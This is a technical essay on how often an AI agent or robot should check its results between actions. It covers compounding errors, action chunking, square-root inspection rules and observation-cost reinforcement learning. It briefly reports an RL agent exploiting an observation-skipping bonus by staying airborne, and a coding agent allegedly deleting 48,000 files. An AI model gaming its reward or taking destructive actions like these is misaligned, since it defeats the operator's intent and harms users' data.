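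This affects how a developer should measure *p* for the batch formula. The formula counts every action after the first error, whether or not that action also fails, so errors that cause more errors don't change the count. But *p* has to be the chance that an action fails when every action before it has succeeded. Suppose an agent fails 5 per cent of the time after a correct action and 60 per cent of the time after a wrong one. In a long log, about 11 per cent of its actions will be wrong. A developer who used that figure for a batch of ten would expect 3.8 actions after the first error, when the correct figure is 2.0. The developer would also underestimate how often those later actions fail, because the first error makes each of them much more likely to be wrong.

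It is also unclear how far this evidence applies inside a batch, where the model has no results to react to. The agents that Rahman and colleagues studied received an observation after each step. Sinha and colleagues came closest to testing this when they kept the number of additions fixed and varied how many the model performed per turn. Qwen3-32B did worse with many short turns, while Gemma3 12B, a smaller model from Google, did worst in the middle of the range. More steps per call therefore don't raise the error rate in every model, and a developer has to measure *p* separately for each batch size.

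### Errors that survive an observation

The second assumption, that an agent corrects an error when it next looks, is wrong more often. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, the agent completed the task after its first mistake only 30.5 per cent of the time, and in 38.5 per cent of runs it never detected the mistake. Agents repairing software often overlooked their mistakes but recovered anyway because the software's responses exposed them, whereas agents in a terminal tended to notice that something was wrong but remain stuck.

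In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), Wang, Wen and colleagues had a language model read 95 failed runs by teams of agents and trace each failure to its origin. The median error occurred 18 per cent of the way through the run. In 72 per cent of runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but in 88 per cent of those cases no agent acted on it. An error can therefore outlast many observations, though these figures come only from failed runs, so they don't measure how often agents overlook evidence in general. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?* (2026) describes one way this happens. An early mistake enters a table, a piece of code or a plan, and the agent reuses it as if it were correct. A missing filter in a database query, for example, can distort every later calculation without producing an error message.

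A simple correction to the formula is to assume that each observation exposes an error with probability *d*. An error that survives to the end of its batch then persists for an average of (1 − *d*)/*d* more batches. If *d* is one half and batches contain ten actions, that adds ten actions to the average of 4.7 in the table, provided the task lasts long enough. Most of the harm then comes from observations that miss the error, and halving the batch size would help less than making the error easier to see.

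Even an agent that has seen an error may repeat it. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) measured how likely a small language model was to write a particular tool call before trying it and after seeing it fail. The probability usually rose, because the failed call was in the model's context and the model tended to copy it. Replacing the exact call with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76 per cent of the effect.

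*When to Intervene?* (2026) reports more encouraging results. It examined 613 pairs of errors in which the agent had recovered from the earlier one by itself. The agent also recovered from 76.0 per cent of later errors of the same type, but from only 47.5 per cent of those of a different type. This may be because the agents reused a correction that had worked, or because some types of error are easier to fix.

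Training can also improve an agent's ability to recover from errors. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, inserted a wrong action and let agents continue from there. On FrozenLake, a game of crossing a grid without falling into a hole, a model succeeded in 51.3 per cent of cases after reinforcement learning, compared with 38.6 per cent before. On a coding test, the figures were 38.5 and 22.9 per cent. But in ordinary situations the trained model's individual actions were no better, and its advantage shrank or vanished when it had only a few turns. An agent that succeeds mainly by correcting itself loses a chance to do so with each action it adds to a batch.

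### Compounding error in robots that imitate

Errors cause further errors more directly in robots that learn from an expert's demonstrations, because a small mistake can put the robot in a situation the expert never showed it.

*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives a bound for this case, which Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier. If a policy errs with probability *ε* per step in the situations that the expert encountered, it can make as many as *T*²*ε* mistakes over a task of *T* steps, and on some problems a policy does this badly. The reasoning is similar to that for the batch formula, since the first mistake can happen at any of *T* steps and can spoil up to *T* later ones. With an error rate of 0.1 per cent and 100 steps, the bound is 10 mistakes, whereas independent errors would give an average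 of 0.1.

The bound becomes *uTε* if the policy keeps its error rate at *ε* in the situations its own actions lead to, and if the expert could recover from any single mistake while adding at most *u* to the total task loss. To train such a policy, Ross and colleagues let it act, asked the expert what it should have done in the situations it reached, and added the answers to the training data. Their method, DAgger, therefore needs the expert to remain available during training.

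Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that quadratic growth is often avoidable without further help from the expert. They trained the policy with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it for giving low probability to the expert's action. If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, this limits the chance that the policy deviates from the expert anywhere in a run, and that limit need not rise with the length of the task. One deviation can spoil at most the whole run, so the expected loss grows in proportion to *T* instead of *T*². If the total reward has a fixed range, such as one point for success, the loss need not grow with *T* at all. These results assume that the learner can represent the expert's policy and uses the same policy at every step, because quadratic growth returns when each step has a separate policy.

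Foster and colleagues' argument assumes that the policy exactly matches the expert's action most of the time. A policy can do this when the action is a chess move or a word, but a robot that chooses a force or a direction will nearly always be slightly off. We then need to know whether that small error grows.

Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that an imitator's error can grow exponentially, even in systems where any disturbance dies away by itself, with or without the expert in control. The result applies to simple policies, which respond smoothly to the current state, ignore the past and add, at most, the same kind of random noise in every state. For any learning method that produces a simple policy, there is such a system in which the policy's error over *T* steps is at least a constant times 1.05ᵀ*εₙ*,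 up to a ceiling. Here *εₙ* is the error that a good learner can achieve on the expert's own data with *n* demonstrations. Over 100 steps, 1.05ᵀ is about 131.

The proof uses two possible systems that a learner can't tell apart using the demonstrations alone. Feedback that stabilises one destabilises the other, so a learner that imitates the expert's feedback risks applying it to the wrong system. Simchowitz and colleagues showed that if the system is unstable to begin with, no method that learns only from the expert's demonstrations can rule out exponential error growth. These are worst cases, and sufficiently varied demonstrations avoid them.

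### How acting without looking can stop the growth

In these examples, the feedback causes the problem. The scalar system shows how, and why a robot might do better by observing less often. Suppose *a* = 0.8, there is no noise, and the robot should keep *x* at zero. If it did nothing, a deviation would shrink by a fifth at each step. But the robot has learned the effect of its actions with the wrong sign. It applies *u* = 0.4*x*, which would reduce the deviation to 0.4*x* if its model were correct. Instead, the deviation grows to 0.8*x* + 0.4*x* = 1.2*x*.

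If the robot observes every step, it repeats the mistake in full each time, and the deviation grows by 20 per cent per step. If it instead plans *k* actions from one observation and executes them all, the planned actions shrink (0.4*x*, 0.16*x*, 0.064*x* and so on) because its model predicts that the deviation will shrink quickly. The real system continues to damp the deviation, which after *k* steps is 2 × 0.8ᵏ − 0.4ᵏ times its starting size.

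| Actions between observations | Deviation after one chunk | Deviation after 24 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 | 79 |
| 2 | 1.12 | 3.9 |
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
| 4 | 0.79 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

With three or more actions per observation, the deviation shrinks, although the robot's model is as wrong as before.

Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025), in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*, proved a general version of this result. Their condition has the long name of exponential incremental input-to-state stability. Take two copies of the system that start in different states and receive different actions. The condition holds if there are constants *C* ≥ 1 and *ρ* between 0 and 1 such that, at every time *t*,

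distance between states ≤ *C* *ρ*ᵗ⁻¹ × initial distance + *C* × Σ *ρ*ᵗ⁻¹⁻ⁱ × difference between actions at step *i*

where the sum runs over all the earlier steps. In other words, the system gradually forgets both where it started and any wrong action it has received. In the scalar example, *C* is 1 and *ρ* is 0.8. The constant *C* allows a deviation to grow for a while, as long as it eventually shrinks.

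Under this condition, a policy is stable on the real system if it is stable on its own model, however inaccurate the model, and if the robot executes enough actions between observations. The required number is

log(*C*, *L*)/log(1/*ρ*)

where log(*C*, *L*) stands for the logarithm of a polynomial in *C* and in *L*, a limit on how sharply the policy responds to a change in the state. The number rises steeply as the system's own damping weakens. With the same *C* and *L*, a system with *ρ* = 0.95 needs more than four times as many actions as one with *ρ* = 0.8. Once the chunk is long enough, the total squared error of a run is at most a constant times the error on the expert's data, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the task.

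Predicting a long chunk isn't enough. If the robot predicts eight actions but observes again after one, the first row of the table still applies. Zhang and colleagues saw the same pattern in a simulated task of hanging up a tool. Executing slightly longer chunks greatly improved the success rate, while the number of predicted actions mattered less.

The guarantee holds only if the system is stable without the policy's feedback. With *a* = 1.2 in the scalar example, a longer chunk would only give the deviation more time to grow. Robot arms often meet the condition because the fast controllers in their motors move the arm to the position the policy specifies. For unstable systems, Zhang and colleagues recommend adding random noise to some of the expert's movements during demonstrations and recording the action the expert intended, so that the policy learns how to return to the path.

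### What happens to an error in practice

*Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (Goyal, 2026) tested whether manipulation tasks meet the condition, using simulations of twelve tasks, including lifting a block, hanging up a tool and opening a kitchen cabinet. At many thousands of moments, Goyal changed the direction or distance of one movement by about as much as a trained policy's typical error. The simulator then replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and Goyal recorded how far the robot's path diverged from the original. For the ten tasks with a trained policy, Goyal also ran a test in which the policy observed and replanned at every step after the error.

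If an error grows or shrinks exponentially, the logarithm of the divergence forms a straight line over time. Goyal fitted such a line at each moment and used its slope as the growth rate, which corresponds to log *ρ* in the theory. A moment counted as unstable if the fitted rate implied at least a doubling over the measured period, as stable if it implied at least a halving, and as unresolved if the change was smaller or too uncertain. These are the percentages for four tasks, at moments from the demonstrations:

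| Task | Steps measured | Stable | Unresolved | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift a block | 24 | 0.0 | 78.9 | 21.1 |
| | 8 | 0.0 | 30.3 | 69.7 |
| Hang up a tool | 24 | 1.4 | 67.4 | 31.3 |
| | 8 | 1.2 | 33.2 | 65.6 |
| Make coffee | 24 | 5.5 | 76.1 | 18.4 |
| | 8 | 5.2 | 52.8 | 42.0 |
| Open a cabinet | 24 | 1.2 | 95.6 | 3.2 |
| | 8 | 2.3 | 23.3 | 74.4 |

In every open-loop test, at most 7 per cent of moments were clearly stable, whichever period Goyal used. Replanning often stopped an error's measured growth, moving the moment from "unstable" to "unresolved", but it seldom made the error shrink, so hardly any moments went from "unstable" to "stable". The policies had learned mostly from successful demonstrations, which contain few examples of recovery.

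The unstable share depends heavily on the period because the two paths separate quickly over the first few steps and then stay about the same distance apart. A line fitted to eight steps mainly captures the growth in distance, while a line fitted to 24 steps averages that growth with the flat part that follows.

This fits poorly with Zhang and colleagues' assumption, which allows an error to grow at first, through the constant *C*, but requires it to shrink afterwards. Over 24 steps, the error mostly didn't shrink. After the initial rise, the tasks behaved more like a scalar system with *a* = 1, in which an error persists without growing. One possible reason is that many robot actions specify a movement from the current position, so a hand that is a centimetre too far to the left stays that far off for the rest of its movements.

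A slowly shrinking error would also count as unresolved. With *ρ* = 0.98, it would still be 62 per cent of its original size after 24 steps. But the median growth rate was above zero in every open-loop test, so slow shrinkage can't have been typical. Rates also varied widely between moments of the same task, so a single *ρ* describes a whole task poorly. The theorem remains correct, but these measurements mean we can't rely on its guarantee for these tasks. Chunking may still work well in them, either because an error that levels off is often small enough to tolerate or for another reason that researchers have proposed.

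Goyal's measurements also show that a short test can badly mislead a developer about a long interval. On the block-lifting task, the median error growth rate over eight steps was 0.090 per step for action chunks planned by the policy. At that rate, an error would grow almost ninefold in 24 steps. When Goyal measured the policy's runs over 24 steps directly, the median rate was 0.019 per step, which implies growth of about 60 per cent. A developer considering an interval of 24 actions should therefore insert errors at several points in the task and follow each one for all 24 actions.

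## Calculate how many actions to take between observations

A developer who knows how often actions fail and how many resources each observation uses can calculate how many actions the agent should take between observations to minimize the total resources spent on observations and errors.

Let *c* now be the cost of one observation (*F* in the earlier formula for a whole task). As before, *p* is the chance that an action fails when every action before it in the batch has succeeded. *D* is the average cost of repairing an action that the agent carried out after an error. A batch of *k* actions costs *c* for the observation at its end, plus *D* for each of the roughly *pk*(*k* − 1)/2 actions that follow an error. Dividing by *k* gives the cost per action:

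*c*/*k* + *pD*(*k* − 1)/2

The formula leaves out the cost of performing the actions and of repairing the one that failed first, because these are about the same at any batch size. As *k* grows, the first term shrinks and the second increases. The slope of the sum is −*c*/*k*² + *pD*/2, which is zero when

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pD*))

A batch must contain a whole number of actions. Lengthening it from *k* to *k* + 1 saves *c*/(*k*(*k* + 1)) per action on observations and adds *pD*/2 per action in repairs, so it is worthwhile as long as *k*(*k* + 1) is less than 2*c*/(*pD*). For *k* = 1, this condition reduces to *pD* < *c*, so the agent should observe after every action if *c* is less than *pD*.

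### An agent that updates customer records

Suppose an agent copies new delivery addresses from a list into a customer database, where each update is one action. In 2 per cent of updates, the agent skips a line of the list. It then enters the wrong address for that customer and every later one until it observes the results. Each observation costs $0.02.

If the database keeps the old addresses, software can correct each wrong record for $0.05. Then 2*c*/(*pD*) is 40, and its square root is about 6.3. Since 5 × 6 is less than 40 and 6 × 7 is more, the agent should look after every six updates. But suppose that each update also makes the warehouse send a parcel, and that recovering a parcel from the wrong address costs $5. Then 2*c*/(*pD*) is only 0.4, and the agent should look after every update. The cost per update, in cents, is:

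| Updates per batch | Repairs at $0.05 | Repairs at $5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 10.67 |
| 6 | 0.58 | 25.33 |
| 12 | 0.72 | 55.17 |
| 20 | 1.05 | 95.10 |

Batches of six cut the cost of each update by about 70 per cent when repairs are cheap, but multiply it by nearly 13 when repairs are expensive. The break-even point is a repair cost of $1, where *pD* equals the price of an observation.

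*D* is an average over all the actions that follow an error, including those the error doesn't affect. If nine errors in ten were typing mistakes that affected only one record, and the tenth shifted the list, *D* would fall from $0.05 to $0.005 and the best batch size would rise to 20 updates.

A developer can use the same formula to save time by measuring *c* and *D* in seconds. An observation took GPT-6 Astra about 7.3 seconds at its highest reasoning effort. If redoing an action takes 10 seconds and 2 per cent of actions fail, the formula gives 8.5 actions between observations. To count both time and money, the developer must put a price on each second of waiting, because *c* and *D* must be in the same unit.

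### Why rough estimates are enough

Only the sum *c*/*k* + *pDk*/2 depends on the batch size, *k*. At the best *k*, the two terms are equal. If the agent uses batches twice that long, the first term halves and the second doubles, so a sum of 1 + 1 becomes 0.5 + 2, an increase of 25 per cent. Batches half as long as the best also increase the sum by 25 per cent. An error of a factor of three in either direction increases it by 67 per cent, and a factor of ten makes it about five times as large.

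The square root makes the rule even less sensitive to errors in its inputs, because a fourfold error in *c*, *p* or *D* changes *k* only by a factor of two. Suppose a developer has seen 4 failures in 200 actions. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 5 per cent, so the best batch could be between 4 and 13 updates. If the developer chooses six, the part of the cost that depends on *k* will be at most about 30 per cent higher than necessary.

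The repair cost needs a more careful estimate, because it can easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, as it would be if the developer had forgotten about the parcels. The developer can check it by running the calculation backwards. *OpenGCUA* tells its agent to look after about five to ten actions in the graphical interface. With a 2 per cent failure rate and observations at $0.02, that range is best if each action after an error costs between 2 and 8 cents to repair. If the developer knows that the real figure is far higher, five to ten actions is too many.

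### Generators, checkpoints and stockrooms

Barlow, Hunter and Proschan studied a version of this problem in 1963, for equipment whose failure nobody notices until an inspection. *Inspection Policies*, a textbook chapter that sets out their model, gives the example of a hospital's standby generator, which can fail while idle. Let *c*₁ be the cost of an inspection, *c*₂ the loss per hour between a failure and its discovery, and *λ* the failure rate per hour. If staff inspect the generator every *T* hours, the expected cost until they discover a failure, apart from replacing the generator, is

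(*c*₁ + *c*₂*T*)/(1 − *e*^(−*λT*)) − *c*₂/*λ*

The average number of inspections up to that point is 1/(1 − *e*^(−*λT*)). The first term charges for each inspection and for the whole interval before it, as though the generator had never worked, and the second gives back the loss for the 1/*λ* hours that it worked on average. The cost is lowest when

*e*^(*λT*) − 1 − *λT* = *λc*₁/*c*₂

For small *λT*, the left side is close to (*λT*)²/2, so *T* is about √(2*c*₁/(*λc*₂)). This is the same as the rule for batches if *c*₁ is the resources one observation uses, *λ* is *p* and *c*₂ is *D*. For the address list with easy repairs, the exact equation gives 6.2 and the approximation gives 6.3.

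*Inspection Policies*, by Barlow and colleagues, also covers equipment that wears out. In one example, the failure rate rises in proportion to age, and the best schedule puts the first inspection at about 206 time units, the second 102 later and the third 85 after that. Finding such a schedule takes trial and error, because each interval depends on the one before. Keller simplified the problem in *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* by treating inspections as a continuous density, a number per hour that can change over time. The best interval at any moment is then √(2*c*₁/(*hc*₂)), where *h* is the current failure rate. If an agent's error rate quadruples late in a long task, its batches should therefore be half as long.

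An approximate schedule works almost as well as the exact optimum. *Inspection policies* (Kaio and Osaki, 1988) compared the optimal schedule with those from three simpler methods for one kind of ageing equipment. The optimal schedule cost 95.11 units and the simpler ones cost between 95.13 and 95.54, although their first inspections came up to 9 time units earlier or 8 later than the optimal schedule's.

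Young (1974), in *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, derived the square-root formula again for computers. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a program's state from which the program can restart after a failure. Operators at the time chose how often to save by rules of thumb that Young thought had no substantial justification. If a save takes *Tₛ* and the mean time between failures is *T_f*, the best interval between saves is about √(2*TₛT_f*). On an IBM 360/50 that Young knew, a save took 15 seconds and a program ran for 14.7 hours on average between failures, so the program should have saved every 21 minutes.

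Young assumed that operators notice a failure immediately. What they lose is the work since the last checkpoint, which is on average half an interval's worth. Inspectors lose about half an interval too, but theirs is the time after the failure, before anyone knows of it. An agent that discovers errors only when it looks, and corrects them by restoring a checkpoint, is worse off than either, because it has to redo the entire batch. A batch contains an error with a probability of about *pk*, and redoing it costs *kr* if each action costs *r*. The cost per action is then *c*/*k* + *pkr*, which is lowest at

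*k* = √(*c*/(*pr*))

Here *c* includes the cost of saving the checkpoint. If an observation and a save together cost $0.02 and redoing an update costs $0.05, the best batch has four or five updates instead of six.

*Tₛ* includes only the time that a save delays the program. *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024) explains that on large systems, the full save can run for several minutes in the background while the program stops for only a few seconds. Similarly, if an agent's software can check a screenshot while the next actions run, *Tₛ* includes only the time that the check delays those actions.

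Young also acknowledged that real failures cluster, because people think they have fixed the cause when they haven't. He assumed failures were independent to keep the formula simple. The batch formula still works when errors cluster, provided the developer measures *p* only up to the first error.

*Inspection Policies* notes that the formula matches the classical stock-control rule for how often a shop should reorder. That rule balances the cost of placing frequent small orders against the cost of storing large ones.

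Economic models in which attention takes effort involve the same trade-off. Suppose a household's monthly loss is *q* times the squared gap between its spending and the amount it can afford, and that this amount drifts at random with variance *s*² per month. Each review of its accounts adds a loss of *c* in time and trouble. With *k* months between reviews, the average variance of the gap is *s*²(*k* − 1)/2, so the average monthly loss is *c*/*k* + *qs*²(*k* − 1)/2 and the best interval is √(2*c*/(*qs*²)) months. The same equation applies to a robot whose position drifts at random, if existing errors neither grow nor shrink on their own.

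### Treating an observation as an action

The square-root rule gives one interval for every situation, but observing may be far more useful at some points in a task than at others. Reinforcement learning researchers deal with this by making observation an action the agent can choose.

The calculation starts from a Markov decision process, a model with a set of states, a set of actions, a reward *r*(*x*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *x*, and a probability for each possible next state. In the ordinary version, the agent learns the new state after every action at no cost. When each observation has a cost *c*, the agent may instead have only a belief *b*, which gives the probability *b*(*x*) of being in each state *x*, given its last observation and its actions since.

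Let *V*(*x*) be the total reward an agent can expect if it knows it is in state *x* and chooses as well as possible from then on, including when to look. *V*(*b*) is the same for a belief. If the agent acts without looking, the best it can expect is

maxₐ [Σₓ *b*(*x*)*r*(*x*, *a*) + *γV*(*b*′)]

where *b*′ is its belief after the action and *γ*, a number no greater than 1, makes later rewards count for less. If it looks first, it can expect

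Σₓ *b*(*x*)*V*(*x*) − *c*

The agent should look if the second quantity is larger. This extends the earlier formula for the value of looking from a single choice to everything the agent will do afterwards.

For the address list, the agent needs to track only the chance that it has already skipped a line. Each further update spreads the cost of the next observation over more updates but adds expected repairs. Another update is worthwhile as long as its expected repair cost is below the average cost per update. After six updates, the chance of a skipped line is 11.4 per cent, so at $0.05 per repair a seventh adds 0.57 cents, just under the average of 0.58 cents. After seven, the chance is 13.2 per cent and an eighth would add 0.66 cents, so the agent should observe first. The square-root rule gave six because it slightly overestimates the repairs, but the difference in cost is less than a thousandth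 of a cent per update.

Larger problems are difficult to solve exactly because the number of possible beliefs grows rapidly. Hansen, Barto and Zilberstein (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning for Mixed Open-loop and Closed-loop Control*, represented each belief by the last state the agent had observed and the list of actions since. They called these pairs memory states. Each observed state is the root of a tree of memory states, which branches at every step into one memory state for each possible next action. When the agent observes again, it moves to the root of the tree for the state it observed.

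Hansen and colleagues showed that the agent can ignore most of the branches. When it has gone from a known state *x* to some memory state without observing, it can add two quantities, the reward it expects to have earned so far and the value it could expect from there if it learned the true state for free. If the total is no better than *V*(*x*), the best value found so far from *x*, no way of continuing without an observation can be better, so the agent can stop exploring that branch. They proved that Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action by trial and error, still finds an optimal policy when these branches are skipped.

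They tested the method on a simulated robot that had to find and stop in one corner of a 20-cell grid. A move succeeded 80 per cent of the time, left the robot where it was 10 per cent of the time and took it sideways the other 10 per cent. The robot gained 100 points for stopping in the right corner and lost 4 for each move and 1 for each observation. Even with a limit of five actions between observations, there were over 64,000 memory states. With the pruning rule and no limit on the interval, Q-learning had to explore fewer than 1,000 states.

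In the optimal policy, the robot looked after one move from some cells and after five from others. If every move after a failed one were wasted, the square-root rule would give two moves between observations. But a robot that fails to move west is usually only one cell behind, and its later moves still take it towards the corner. Most of those moves need no repair, so *D* is much less than the 4-point penalty for a move. A developer who counts every action after an error as wasted can therefore make an agent look too often.

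### What agents learn when each look has a price

Hansen and colleagues' agent chooses actions using a list of what it has done since its last observation. Later research gives agents other substitutes for a fresh observation. In *Active Measure Reinforcement Learning for Observation Cost Minimization*, Bellinger, Coles and colleagues (2020) had an agent choose both an action and whether to observe the result at each step. If it didn't observe, it guessed the next state from a table of what had followed the same action before. They judged the agent by its costed return, the sum of its rewards minus the penalties for its observations.

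| Game | Agent | Steps | Observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen Lake | Always observes | 13.99 | 13.99 |
| Frozen Lake | May skip | 18.52 | 10.50 |
| Taxi | Always observes | 14.83 | 14.83 |
| Taxi | May skip | 15.30 | 12.13 |

In Frozen Lake, the agent that could skip observations made 3.5 fewer of them but took 4.5 more steps, so skipping would improve the score only if the penalty for a step were less than about three quarters of the penalty for an observation. In Taxi, a game about collecting and delivering passengers, the agent made 2.7 fewer observations and took half a step more. The penalty was 1 point for a step and only 0.01 for an observation, so by these averages the extra half step lost more points than the skipped observations saved.

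The table of guesses also has to be good before the agent relies on it. In a randomised version of a simpler game, agents that stopped observing too soon lost track of their position and needed more steps and more observations. Agents that started with a stronger preference for observing avoided this problem.

In *Balancing Information with Observation Costs in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Bellinger, Drozdyuk and colleagues used standard deep-learning agents and a simpler substitute for skipped observations. An agent that skipped an observation received the last one again, labelled as stale. In Cartpole, the agent earns a point for each step, up to 200, that it keeps a pole balanced on a moving cart. When 0.1, 0.2 or 0.3 points were deducted for each observation, the best net scores were about 190, 180 and 170. An agent that balanced the pole for all 200 steps but observed at every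 step would have scored 180, 160 and 140.

These figures are the rewards an agent would get by balancing the pole throughout and observing every second step, which is how the agents behaved at all three observation penalties. Under the square-root rule, tripling the penalty should lengthen the interval by about 70 per cent. The interval stayed the same because an agent with only one old observation and no other memory could act for just one step without a new one. Agents with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, cut their observations by more than half. A limited ability to predict can therefore keep the interval shorter than the penalty alone would justify.

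The Deep Dynamic Multi-Step Observationless Agent, or DMSOA, decides on several steps at once. Bellinger, Crowley and Tamblyn (2023), in *Dynamic Observation Policies in Observation Cost-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, trained one network to choose an action and another to choose how many times to repeat it before observing. They compared DMSOA with a one-step agent of the earlier kind, which decides at every step whether to look. The average number of steps per observation was:

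| Game | DMSOA | One-step agent |
|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 2.3 | 1.4 |
| Acrobot | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Lunar Lander | 2.6 | 1.3 |

In Acrobot, where the agent swings a jointed arm above a line, DMSOA observed more often per step than the one-step agent but reached the line sooner. The one-step agent tended to stop observing for good once it expected to succeed. This saved more observations than DMSOA when the agent was right, but when it was wrong, it took much longer to finish, lost at Pong or risked crashing the lander. DMSOA can't stop observing this way because every series of repeated actions ends with an observation.

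Lunar Lander also shows how a badly designed incentive to skip observations can reward the wrong behaviour. DMSOA landed more often and in fewer steps, yet the one-step agent had a slightly higher costed return. The experiment gave agents a small bonus for each step without an observation, so an agent could increase its return by staying in the air. Penalising each observation instead avoids that incentive.

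Both agents adjusted their intervals to the situation. In Pong, they observed less often while the ball was travelling away from their paddle and more often when it was near either player. A single average for *p* and *D* would not capture this difference. However, DMSOA can only repeat one action between observations, which suits pushing a cart but not filling in a form, where every action is different.

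Other researchers have made the decision easier to calculate. Krale, Simão and Jansen (2023), in *Act-Then-Measure*, split it into two parts. The agent first chooses its action as if any later uncertainty about the state would not matter, then calculates whether observing the result is worth the penalty for observing. They proved a limit on how much reward this shortcut can lose. An agent using it can't choose an action because it makes the next state easier to predict, as a person in a dark room might walk to the wall. *Reinforcement Learning with Action-Triggered Observations* (2025) covers both observations that the agent requests at a penalty and sensors that report only occasionally, and assigns values to whole sequences of actions instead of listing every possible history.

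In some systems, a formula gives an agent's loss from never observing. *Performance Gaps Between Open-Loop, Certainty-Equivalent, and Optimal Control Under Action-Dependent Observations* (2026) examines linear systems with costs that grow as the square of the deviation. The best plan without observations uses the same control rule as a controller that treats its latest estimate of the state as exact, but applies it to the average state predicted at the start. The random spread around that average therefore adds to the plan's cost at every step.

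Observing something can also change it. *Active Measuring in Reinforcement Learning With Delayed Negative Effects* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) considers a health app that decides when to send users advice and when to survey them about their condition. A survey reveals the user's state but may harm later results, for instance if people tire of answering. Gao and colleagues proved that observing can still be worthwhile, because an agent that knows the state learns faster and chooses better. In the square-root rule, *c* should include this harm.

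### Where the square-root rule fails

The rule assumes that each further action after an error adds the same expected cost. That assumption fails if errors grow exponentially. Take the robot hand whose deviation from its path carries over from one step to the next by a factor of *a*. Suppose the loss is proportional to the squared prediction error, and that an observation costs 50 times the average loss from a single step's disturbance. If *a* = 1, the square-root rule gives 10 steps between observations. In units of that single-step loss, the average cost per step is:

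| Steps between observations | *a* = 0.8 | *a* = 1 | *a* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 17.5 | 17.7 | 17.8 |
| 6 | 9.9 | 10.8 | 12.9 |
| 10 | 7.0 | 9.5 | 22.0 |
| 12 | 6.3 | 9.7 | 35.7 |
| 20 | 4.9 | 12.0 | 380 |

With *a* = 1.2, the best interval is 6 steps, and the 10 steps from the rule cost 71 per cent more. Halving the best interval no longer raises the cost by as much as doubling it. Halving adds 38 per cent, while doubling nearly triples the cost. If errors may be growing, a developer should therefore choose the shorter of two plausible intervals. With *a* = 0.8, the robot should not observe at all. The cost keeps falling as the interval gets longer, because the error levels off before it does enough harm to justify an observation at this cost.

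A second assumption is that an observation reveals any error. If it does so only with probability *d*, some errors survive into later batches, and including the actions that follow them gives

*k* = √(2*c*/(*pD*) × *d*/(2 − *d*))

Kaio and Osaki derived the same correction for inspections that can miss a failure. If the agent updating addresses notices a skipped line only half the time, its best batch shrinks from six updates to four. By the same formula, a check that always reveals the error can take up to three times as long as one that reveals it half the time and still be worth using, so a slower check that reads back the customer's name may be the better choice. *Optimal Scheduling of Fallible Inspections* gives an exact solution for checks that can be wrong and also take time.

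Kaio and Osaki also allowed for false alarms, and found that the first interval should be longer than the later ones. The equipment is known to work at the start, but an inspection that finds nothing wrong may have missed a failure, so the next inspection should come sooner.

The correction applies only if each new observation has another chance of revealing the error. If the screenshot shows the new address and the word "Saved" but not the customer's name, the agent could take a hundred such screenshots without discovering that it had skipped a line. These errors do the same harm at any interval, so they don't belong in *p*, and leaving them out makes the best batch longer. In the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents never detected their first mistake 38.5 per cent of the time. If the same share of skipped lines could never be seen in the screenshots, the best batch would grow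 from six updates to eight, and the agent would need a different kind of observation to find the rest. Before changing the interval, a developer therefore has to find out whether agents miss errors by chance or because the evidence isn't on the screen.

Finally, *D* has to be an amount of money. A company can estimate the cost of recovering a parcel, but money can't undo sending a medical record to a stranger. Even if *D* is set so high that the agent observes after every action, the first failed action will already have done its harm, which the rule leaves out.

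## Observe before actions that cannot be undone

In the example where each address update also sent a parcel, the company would lose an average of 10 cents per update even if the agent observed the result of every one, because the misaddressed parcels would already have left. Observing the result of a deletion, a payment, a message or a saw cut can likewise reveal a mistake but can't prevent it.

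An observation just before the action can prevent the loss. Let *q* be the chance that the action the agent is about to take is wrong, *L* the loss if it goes ahead, and *d* the chance that an observation reveals the mistake first. If an observation costs *c*, the agent should observe first when

*qdL* > *c*

For the parcels, *q* is 0.02 and *L* is $5, so an observation that costs $0.02 is worthwhile if it catches more than one mistake in five. If no amount of money can make up for the loss, the agent should always observe first.

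The value of *d* depends on whether the observation checks the facts that make the action safe. Before a payment, those facts are the payee, the account number, the amount and whether somebody has already paid the invoice. A new screenshot of the Pay button shows none of them. Before a cut, a robot needs to know the distance between the blade and the mark, and it can't get that from a photo that only shows the board is on the table.

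Agents sometimes take account of a decisive fact only after they have acted. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) examines agents that act on a partial view of the evidence. In one test with paged results, the model Qwen3.5-27B often cancelled a record, and in 63 per cent of those runs its final message then mentioned another record that matched the request. The check before acting can be short, since showing agents how many other records depended on the one in question stopped them about as often as listing those records.

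The result of a check can also go out of date before the agent acts on it. *When AI Agents Commit* (2026) therefore requires the result of a successful check to stay protected until the action uses it. One way to protect it is to make the action conditional, for example by deleting a record only if it is still at version 7. The software can test such a condition inside a batch without another model call.

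One observation can cover many irreversible actions. An agent that has to delete 40 files can list them all, check the list and delete them in one batch, provided each deletion fails if its file has changed. A single action can also do enormous damage, so counting actions is a poor way to limit it. According to TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’*, the coding agent Claude Code allegedly deleted 48,000 files in 103 seconds.

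### Sorting actions by the way back

A developer can sort an agent's actions with five questions:

1. Does the action change anything outside the agent? If not, the agent can batch it freely.
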